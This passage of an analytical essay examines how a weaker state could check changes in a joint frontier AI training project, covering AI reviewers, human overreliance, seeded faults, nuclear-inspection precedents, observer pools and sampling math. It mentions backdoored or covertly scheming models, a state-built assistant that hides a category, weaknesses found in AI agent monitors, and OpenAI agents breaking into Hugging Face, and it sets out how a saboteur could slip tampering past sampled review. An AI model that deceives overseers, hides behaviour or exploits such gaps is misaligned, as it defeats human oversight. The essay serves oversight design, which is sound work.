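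An AI reviewer can also approve a fix without examining it. In some reviews the models skipped their reasoning step, and they approved the fix every time. At low effort, Opus approved 18 fixes this way, 6 of them wrong. State B should therefore set the effort level itself rather than leave it to whoever pays for the computing time.

False alarms waste a signatory's time and damage their credibility. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. *SeRe* (2026) cites a study of older automatic checkers in which combining several tools found more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of developers said that AI comments were incomplete at least half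 the time, and 32% blamed incorrect feedback on the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the project. Judging data mixes and reward settings depends on the same kind of knowledge.

A person working with an AI assistant does not always find more defects than a person alone. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 defects in small programs and had 29 developers review the programs, sometimes starting from a ChatGPT review. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) studied a related task, writing tests that expose planted defects, and compared 30 people who used an AI model with 48 from an earlier experiment who did not.

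| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found in review (median) | 50% | 50% |
| Average review time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Test writers who found no defect at all | 7 of 48 | 1 of 30 |
| Test writers who raised no false alarm | 16 of 48 | 3 of 30 |

In the review experiment, ChatGPT found 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers added only a few minor findings. They kept 89% of its comments and mostly stayed on the lines it had pointed to. The study used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. A stronger assistant would find more faults, but it wouldn't necessarily make people search harder for the ones it missed.

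*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI paper by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), reports that AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. Teams of a person and an AI critic caught about as many as the AI alone, but with fewer invented bugs. The people seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which would also help a signatory who has to defend each refusal to State A.

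There is little evidence that assistants help less experienced people most. If they did, State B would gain more from them than State A. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that programmers without an AI model did as well as or better than those with one on most measures. The exceptions were complete novices, who got help with simple bugs, and experts in the programming language, who saved some time. Experts often recognised when the model's answers were made up, while novices were "at a serious risk of failure". The study had a small sample and used GPT-4o mini, a small model even then. The engineer from State B is neither a novice nor an expert, so the study offers him little guidance.

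### Explanations that make bad advice convincing

The signatory may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one, so an assistant that explains a change may be no safer than one that only approves or rejects it, even though he can follow its reasoning. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are short statements of conditions a program's output must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt equally confident about both. If accepting an assertion counts as signing it, *a* was 0.74 and *b* was 0.51.

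AI-written explanations did not improve people's judgements overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, yet people were more confident with a poor explanation than with none (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). The assertions came from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people's reliance on an AI when answering difficult factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. State B's assistant should therefore show evidence the signatory can open. "The new filter improves quality" is an explanation, while a table of removed examples, with a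 link to each, is closer to a source.

Asking the signatory how much he trusts the tool wouldn't show how often he follows it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people received AI reviews with three levels of explanation. They trusted the reviews most when the explanations were most detailed, but they agreed with the AI most often, 89% of the time, when the explanations were moderate.

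Unsure people are especially easy to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave an answer and then received an AI model's advice. By the end of the sessions without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time, compared with 44% for confident ones. Feedback made people rely less on a bad adviser, but a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded unsure participants 61% of the time, compared with 21% for very confident ones. A weaker signatory will often be unsure, so the person who most needs the assistant may also find it hardest to resist its wrong advice.

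### Tools from the proposer's state

All this assumes that the assistant's advice is meant to help. If State A built the assistant, the second signatory is now deferring to State A's software instead of its engineer. State A could train the assistant to give excellent advice on everything else but never to suggest the reporting of security flaws as a category to count. The signatory would find the assistant right month after month and come to rely on it. The sceptics could then say that premise 4 still holds, because State B gets its expertise from the party it is supposed to check.

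Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem with their measuring instruments. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which sought ways to inspect plutonium from weapons programmes without revealing how the weapons were built. An instrument would measure the contents of a closed container and show inspectors only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host country wanted to be sure that the instrument leaked no secrets, and the inspectors wanted to be sure that the result was correct. Specialists use the term "authentication" for establishing that the result is correct.

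One option is for both signatories to design the tool together. From 2007, the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, jointly developed an instrument of this kind. Norwegian experts could not see inside a British warhead, but they could know how the instrument worked because they had helped design it.

Another method is random selection. Suppose the host builds ten identical instruments, and the inspectors choose one to use and four others to take apart. If the host has rigged one, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it and a 40% chance that they find it. If the host has rigged two, the chance that the inspectors use one without finding the other rises only to 11%, but the chance that they find at least one rises to 67%. The method works only if taking an instrument apart would reveal the rigging.

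Inspectors can also test an instrument on samples whose contents they already know. These methods carry over to software unevenly:

| Method | Simple program, such as a hash or a count | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Works well, since both sides can read every line | Both sides can agree on the training data, but can't read the result |
| Random selection | Works for the computers, not for copies of the program | The same |
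| Taking it apart | Engineers can read the code and build the program themselves | Tools for examining a model's internals often miss hidden behaviour |
| Known samples | Quick and convincing | Useful, but a hidden trigger may not appear in the samples |

State B can choose at random which computer runs the program, which changes to re-run, and which of several AI reviewers examines a change. A proposer who doesn't know which reviewer will examine her work can't keep adjusting it to get that reviewer's approval. Choosing among copies of the program achieves nothing because the copies are all the same.

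State B can write the simple tools itself. An engineer who has never trained a frontier model can write a short program that counts removed examples by subject. But even a program that implements its written rule perfectly can miss something if the rule leaves out part of what people wanted. For example, if nobody lists security reports as a category, the program will never count them. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes this limit for engineering checks in general.

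An AI reviewer is harder to replace, since the states with the best proposers probably also have the best models. State B could choose a model from a third country, or one whose weights anyone can download, and run it on its own computers. It may have to accept a weaker reviewer to get an independent one. State A will worry that the reviewer could leak State A's methods, so the computers should have no connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of an AI evaluator that both sides trust, but say it would require favourable developments in AI technology.

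### Two reviewers who share a model

If State A's engineer checks her filter with an AI model before submitting it, and State B's engineer then checks it with the same model, the record would show two reviews by two states. If the model misses 45% of bad changes, two independent reviews would both miss only about 20%. But the second run of the same model may repeat the first. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, it gave the same verdict every time. With so small a sample, that result is consistent with up to about 16% of verdicts changing, but it gives no reason to expect a second run to catch many of the bad changes the first one missed.

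Using two different models helps if they fail on different changes. Let *m* be the chance that each model misses a bad change and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If each model misses 45% of bad changes (*m* = 0.45), both miss 20% of them when their errors are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), 33% when *ρ* is 0.5, and 45% when *ρ* is 1. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Tan also cites a study that found models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

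The Django experiment gives a small example of different models missing the same faults. A bug had led the researchers to leave out three fixes, and they later had all three models review them at every effort setting. By the corrected labels, two of the fixes were wrong, yet all 18 reviews of those two approved them. The three models come from one company, so this may be an extreme case. But State B shouldn't count a second AI review as independent until it has tested both models on changes with known faults and measured how often they miss the same ones.

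A moderately skilled person working alongside an AI reviewer could add more than a second AI reviewer with a better score, because he may notice different things, provided he hasn't read the AI's review first.

### Judging before reading the advice

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers an automated review only after they have finished their own. The engineer from State B would examine the filter and record whether he would sign. The system would lock that answer, then show him the proposer's note and finally the AI's review. He could change his mind, but the system would keep both answers.

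Engineers may not like having to review code before they see the AI's review. At a Swedish company studied in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, although their preference depended on how serious the change was and how well they knew the code. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which measures that made people deliberate reduced overreliance on AI, but people rated those measures less favourably. A joint project therefore shouldn't choose its review tool based on which one the signatories prefer.

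Keeping both answers also lets State B measure the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. If the signatory keeps changing "refuse" to "sign" after reading the AI's review, State B should have someone recheck those changes.

The project also needs a rule for when the signatory and the AI reviewer disagree. Suppose that the signatory alone would sign 70% of tampered changes and 98% of sound ones, and the AI reviewer would approve 45% of tampered changes and 94% of sound ones. If an objection from either is enough to stop a change, between 15% and 45% of tampered changes will get through, depending on how often both miss the same change. If the signatory drops his objection whenever the AI approves, at least 45% will get through. The first rule would also stop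 up to 8% of sound changes, or about three a month if he reviews 40 a month.

Requiring written reasons for an approval could also keep the second signatory checking, but only if the form asks for something he has to find out. He could write "I reviewed the filter and found no problems" without checking anything. The form could instead ask him to name the subject with the largest loss, give the number of examples removed, and say what result would have made him refuse. An AI assistant could still write these answers for him, so somebody should occasionally ask him to explain an entry aloud.

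Without such rules, the tools may replace the person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. The share of changes with any human review fell to 68%, while the share with automated review rose to 84%. Human reviews that only approved a change grew faster than those with substantive comments.

### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a known, harmless defect that somebody inserts to test whether a reviewer finds it. At airports, software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a threat. A message then shows them that the weapon was fake, or that they missed it, and supervisors can see each screener's results.

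A joint project could do the same with changes. Experts would take an honest filter and alter its scoring model so that it also marked down, for example, criticism of one member's government. The altered filter would arrive in the signatory's normal queue under a real proposer's name. After he decided whether to approve it, the system would tell him what it was and withdraw it before it reached the model. The experts would have to deposit the altered filter's hash in a sealed list beforehand, so that a saboteur who was caught could not claim that the change had only been a test.

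A licensing examination can't replace seeded faults, because the second signatory knows he is being tested and examines every change. The result therefore mostly measures *s*, his ability to notice a fault. Seeded faults arrive on ordinary days, so they measure the whole product *csr*, which covers whether he looks, notices and refuses. If he found 60% of the faults in his examination but stops only 30% at work, he doesn't need more training. His locked first answers would help show whether he missed the faults he didn't stop or noticed them and signed anyway.

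It takes a fair number of faults to tell those two rates apart. If he stops each fault with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that he stops at least *k* out of *n* is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*^*i* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* faults from *n*. State B sets a pass mark *k* and wants both kinds of error to be rare:

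| Seeded faults | Pass mark | Chance that a 30% signatory passes | Chance that a 60% signatory fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15% | 17% |
| 20 | 9 | 11% | 6% |
| 28 | 13 | 5% | 5% |

State B needs 28 seeded faults to keep both errors to about 5%, and roughly twice as many to keep them to 1%. If the signatory reviews 40 real changes and four seeded ones a month, the measurement takes seven months. With ten seeded changes a month, it takes less than three months, but a fifth of the changes he reviews are fake. All 28 faults should come from the signing point where he works.

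A signatory who stops all 28 faults might still miss as many as one in nine or ten in the long run. Tan gives a standard rule that if no failure occurs in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

Some of the seeded faults should be ones the AI assistant is known to approve. They would show whether the signatory ever overrules it, and each one he missed would teach him about the assistant's weaknesses. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, this kind of feedback brought people's reliance on the AI closer to its real reliability. State B should also run every seeded fault through its tools without the signatory, to measure how much he adds.

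The airports' experience also suggests a limit to this method. News organisations reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been seeing fake threat images for years. The tests covered whole checkpoints, including searches of passengers, so they don't measure the X-ray screeners alone. But a person can become good at finding the fake images in the library and still miss what a determined opponent brings, and a saboteur in a joint project will look for a kind of fault that nobody has seeded.

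Seeding also requires State A to let other people submit faulty changes in its engineers' names without warning the signatory. State A might agree, because the results would show whether the delays it complains about achieve anything. Finding people to write the faults is harder, because they must know frontier training well enough to invent a tampered reward setting that looks legitimate, and State B can't ask State A's engineers to do it.

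## Borrowing expertise from a pool of observers

If State B can't train its engineers in time and no tool can replace their judgement, it can still consult other experts. An observer pool is a standing group of experts whom the second signatory can consult, none of whom work for the proposer's state. An experienced observer might have asked the engineer from State B how many security reports the new filter removed. In premise 4 of their argument, the sceptics deny that State B can borrow such people in time. Whether they are right depends on what the observers are allowed to do, how many there are, and whose side they are on.

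### What an observer may do

| Role | What the observer can do | Who has real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on request | Answer the second signatory's questions before he signs | The observer, but only over changes he asks about |
| Delaying a change | Hold a change for a fixed time while someone examines it | The proposer's state, once it has answered the observer's questions |
| Signing in State B's place | Approve or refuse the change | The observer |
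| Reviewing a sample afterwards | Examine some signed changes and report any tampering | The two signatories, who know that someone may check their work |

An adviser leaves State B with formal authority, but real authority passes to the adviser whenever the signatory follows the advice. The arrangement also depends on the signatory knowing when to ask. The note on the filter was short, accurate and dull, so he saw no reason to call anyone. A project could require consultation for changes to the data mix and reward settings, where frontier experience matters most.

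The power to delay gives an observer some leverage without a final say. If 10,000 chips sit idle for three days at $2 per chip-hour, the delay costs $1.44 million, so State A has a strong reason to answer questions quickly, but also a reason to complain about the observer. The members would probably limit the number of delays, and a saboteur could then wait until the observers had used them up.

An observer who signs in State B's place could meet the US Air Force's standard of competence, which State B's own engineer couldn't. But the observer would then be consenting on State B's behalf as well as judging the change. State B would do better to have its engineer keep its digital key and confirm which files will run, while the observer alone decides whether the change is sound. Neither could leave their job to the other, because the two jobs would be separate.

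Reviewers who examine a change after it is signed can't stop it, but they can spend weeks on it. If they finish before the project releases the weights, the members can still undo the damage, though they may have to repeat some training. For these reviewers, "in time" means before release rather than before the signature, which makes premise 4 much harder to defend.

### Two inspectorates that share experts

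Argentina and Brazil have pooled nuclear inspectors since the early 1990s through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It has a small permanent staff and a list of inspectors, by most accounts roughly a hundred, about half from each country. Most of them work at nuclear authorities, laboratories and companies, and ABACC calls them up for individual missions. Each government proposes candidates, a commission with two members from each country decides who goes on the list, and the agency's secretariat chooses whom to send. During a mission, the inspectors answer to the secretariat rather than to their usual employers.

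To keep the results impartial, ABACC sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine plants and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. The inspectors collect their instruments and seals from the agency, carry out the inspection with the plant's operator present, then write a report. Their training courses are short because they already know the field. In August 2025, 12 Brazilians spent four days learning about the cameras and similar systems in Argentine facilities, according to ABACC (2025). That December, the agency ran a five-day course on Brazil's enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA, partly at the plant in Resende.

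Part-time inspectors keep their knowledge current by working in the industry, and each has a national interest in inspecting the neighbour's plants closely. Neither ABACC nor the IAEA, which inspects alongside it, has publicly reported that either country diverted material, but as with the IAEA's own inspections, this doesn't show how much the inspectors would miss. A more important limit is that the arrangement relies on Argentina and Brazil having fairly similar nuclear industries, so that each country's inspectors can check the other's plants. If State B sent its engineers to inspect State A in the same way, the expertise gap would remain. A joint project would have to draw its observers from several countries to get the same benefit.

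The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs experts for missions that may never happen. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has carried out a real on-site inspection under it. It would let a team of up to 40 people search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion, and the team would have to arrive within six days of a request. States nominate specialists in fields such as seismology and radiation measurement, and the organisation trains them through courses and field exercises. In 2014, a team spent five weeks in Jordan investigating a fictional explosion. The organisers knew what was there to find, so they could see what the team missed, much as a project can with seeded faults.

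Two of the treaty's selection rules would suit an observer pool. No national of the inspected state or of the state that requested the inspection may join the team. A state can also reject a listed inspector, but once it has been told of an inspection, it can no longer reject anyone named for that mission. Under a similar rule, State A could object to an observer on security grounds when the observer joined the pool, but not after the observer had started asking about a particular filter.

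A signatory who has to decide by tomorrow can't wait six days, and one who receives 40 changes a month needs help more often than a rarely used roster could provide. A joint project might use a few resident observers for routine work and keep a larger list for disputes or for the decision to release the weights.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to work with external auditors or evaluators. These commitments are the closest existing examples of outside experts examining frontier training from inside the companies.

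In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

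OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms and argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Like an employee's, with some exceptions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow, and needs approval to publish |
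| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards | Still at an early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months, with agreed models and staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of tests that follow post-training | Selected models and results, for six weeks |
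| Goodfire | OpenAI | Examine models' internals during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined |

Apollo's terms show how the organisation under review can keep control. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo may examine training code, datasets and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

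A second signatory's adviser couldn't work well under these conditions. If the adviser suspected that a scoring model marked down security reports, State A could rule that the question lay outside the agreed scope. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify many kinds of claims about AI development, but a whistleblower is unlikely to be among the employees the company selects. Existing standards wouldn't solve the problem either. Bodkin and colleagues note that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the people who built the system.

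None of the announced agreements appears to let an evaluator block or delay a change. The evaluators advise the company or report on it, so the company keeps both formal and real authority. A treaty could give a joint project's observers more power, because the states that share the costs would write the terms together.

Some evidence suggests that skilled outsiders can find faults quickly. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from another organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. Many capable engineers at both companies had overlooked these weaknesses. This counts against premise 4, although the outsiders were looking for openings in a system they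 could attack repeatedly, not for one tampered change among hundreds of honest ones.

A rushed investigation is less reassuring. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous.

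### What reviewing a sample achieves

Observers who review signed changes afterwards can't read them all. Suppose they review a fraction *s*, chosen at random, and recognise tampering with probability *d* when they review a tampered change. If a saboteur makes *k* tampered changes, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*

If observers review 10% of changes and recognise half of the tampering they see, *sd* is 0.05, so they have a 5% chance of catching a single tampered change and about a 23% chance of catching at least one of five. The chance rises just above 50% at 14 tampered changes. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against a saboteur who needs only one change, but a much better one against someone who has to keep adjusting a model over a whole run.

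Observers can improve these odds by concentrating on the riskiest changes. Suppose engineers sign 480 changes a year, of which 80 affect the data mix or the reward settings, and the observers have time for 48 reviews. A uniform sample covers 10% of all changes. A weighted sample might cover 40 of the 80 risky changes and 8 of the other 400. If 80% of tampering is in the risky group, the chance of catching a given tampered change rises from 5% to 20% for the same number of reviews.

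| Tampered changes | Uniform sample | Weighted sample, 80% of tampering in the risky group | Weighted sample, saboteur avoids the risky group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 68% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 10% |

The last column shows what happens if the saboteur learns how the observers choose which changes to read and moves her tampering to the ones they seldom read. This matters less if she can do less damage there, or if fingerprints and repeated tests would expose her anyway.

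The members could set the sampling rate for each group according to what would deter her. Suppose State A gains 10 from undetected tampering in the risky group and 1 elsewhere, and loses 40 if it is caught. By the deterrence threshold, the chance of detection must exceed 20% in the first group and about 2.4% in the second. With *d* at 0.5, the observers would have to review just over 40% of the risky changes and 5% of the others, or about 52 reviews a year. Applying the higher rate to all changes would take 192 reviews. These values are invented, and real members would argue about them, but the comparison shows why the observers should keep sampling both groups but needn't sample them equally.

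The formula also assumes that the observers have a fresh chance to notice something in each change they review. Suppose all five tampered changes use the same trick, and there is a 50% chance that the observers know how to recognise it. With a 10% sample, the chance of catching at least one is 20%, slightly below the 23% the formula gives. But if the observers reviewed every change, the chance would be 50%, while the formula would give 97%. More reviews by the same observers would not raise that 50%, so the project would need an observer with different experience.

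A saboteur can make tampering harder to find by splitting it between two changes, such as a data source and a later reward setting, because an observer then has to see both. If each change has an independent 10% chance of being picked for review, the chance that both are picked is 1%. If observers also read every change related to the ones they pick, the chance that they see both rises to 19%, because picking either one is enough. The archive would therefore have to show which changes affect the same part of the model, and someone other than the proposer should record those links.

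### Finding enough observers

Anthropic (2023) told the US government that at least some outside auditors would need deep machine-learning experience. Few people have it, and the companies that train frontier models compete for them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

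He is probably right about a whole laboratory, but a joint project's observers would look only at changes that need two signatures. Bodkin and colleagues' estimate for a pilot of their comprehension audits comes to about 45 hours per audit. If a review took as long, 52 reviews a year would take about 2,300 hours, which is less than one and a half people's working time. Examining all 80 risky changes before anyone signs them would take about two people, and examining all 480 changes would take 13.

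A pool needs more people than these figures suggest, because nobody is expert in every part of the pipeline and some observers will be ill, busy or barred from a particular change. Even so, 15 or 20 people might be enough. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, enough to pay 20 observers $1 million a year each for three and a half years. A project that can afford a frontier training run could afford this. It is less certain that 20 suitable people would take the job, and nobody appears to have tried to recruit them.

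### Whose experts they are

Most people with frontier experience probably gained it at laboratories in the leading state. They may have friends there, share the engineers' assumptions, or hope to go back. Excluding all of them would leave almost nobody, so the project should distinguish people who only used to work at these laboratories from those who still have a financial or career interest in them. An observer who left State A's laboratory two years ago and sold her shares has less reason to protect it than one who holds its stock or is waiting for a job offer.

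Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard. It relies mainly on donations, accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies, and reports that it has taken no funding from the companies themselves. But those companies give it large amounts of free model use, and it can't do much of its work without their cooperation.

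Other evaluators have closer financial ties. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. State B shouldn't rely on an observer that State A might buy, though such arrangements may produce useful research.

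Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. In a joint project, a common fund should pay the observers, as with the IAEA's inspectors, and State A should have no say in which observer examines which change. If the project draws two observers at random for each change, the rules should also require at least one to come from another state. Otherwise, if 12 of the 20 observers in the pool are State A's nationals, there is a 35% chance that both of those drawn will be.

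### Keeping secrets and keeping up

An observer who examines reward settings learns which ones work, and may later sell that knowledge or take it home. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. The METR team has accepted binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. An observer's own organisation can also be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

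In 2004, Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of its centrifuges at Resende, saying it needed to protect its technology, and the two sides agreed on a way to verify the material without one. Observers in a joint project could protect secrets in a similar way, by working only on the project's computers and taking no files away. They also wouldn't have to publish anything, which removes the main source of conflict between evaluators and companies. They could tell the members' representatives that a filter removes 89% of security reports without revealing how the scoring model works.

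Some risk of leaks would remain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and accept that verifying it could leak sensitive information. State A might reasonably decide that the risk is too high for a particular method, and the change would then count as unchecked.

Observers' skill also goes out of date after they leave research. ABACC avoids this by using people who still work in the industry, but an engineer who still works for a frontier laboratory has reason to learn the project's secrets for a rival employer, or to please State A for the sake of their job. Fixed terms are a reasonable compromise. If observers serve for three years and a third of them leave each year, their average time away from research is about 18 months, and a pool of 18 needs six recruits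 a year. Reviewing new methods would also slow the decline in their skill. Testing them every year with faults planted in recent changes would let the project measure *d* instead of guessing it.

However, restrictions make recruitment harder. A ban on working for a competitor for two years after leaving the pool would protect State A's secrets, but few ambitious researchers would accept five years away from the frontier. The project could pay them through the two years or let them work at universities, but it might still have to settle for a shorter ban.

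### Deferring to the observer

The second signatory may follow the observer as readily as he followed the proposer. An observer who says "this looks fine" gives him an easy reason to stop checking, and he can't judge her expertise any better than he could judge the proposer's.

This kind of deference does less harm because the signatory relies on someone who didn't write the change and doesn't work for the state that did. A patient who can't read an X-ray is right to rely on a radiologist, but not on one who works for the company the patient is suing. With a second expert, the signatory can also watch the experts debate and, like Goldman's novice, learn from it if one side leaves objections unanswered.

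The greater danger is that the observer also defers to the proposer. The two may have trained in the same laboratory, and the observer may know the proposer's reputation. She should therefore record her own view before reading the proposer's note and test results, as the signatory does, and the project should include some changes with deliberate faults among those she reviews.

State B also needs to keep some judgement of its own, since it has to decide whether to renew an observer's term and what to do when two observers disagree. Its engineer could sit in on the reviews and write down his own decision before the observer speaks. The project could then see how often he misses what she finds, and whether he begins to ask for the narrow count before she does.
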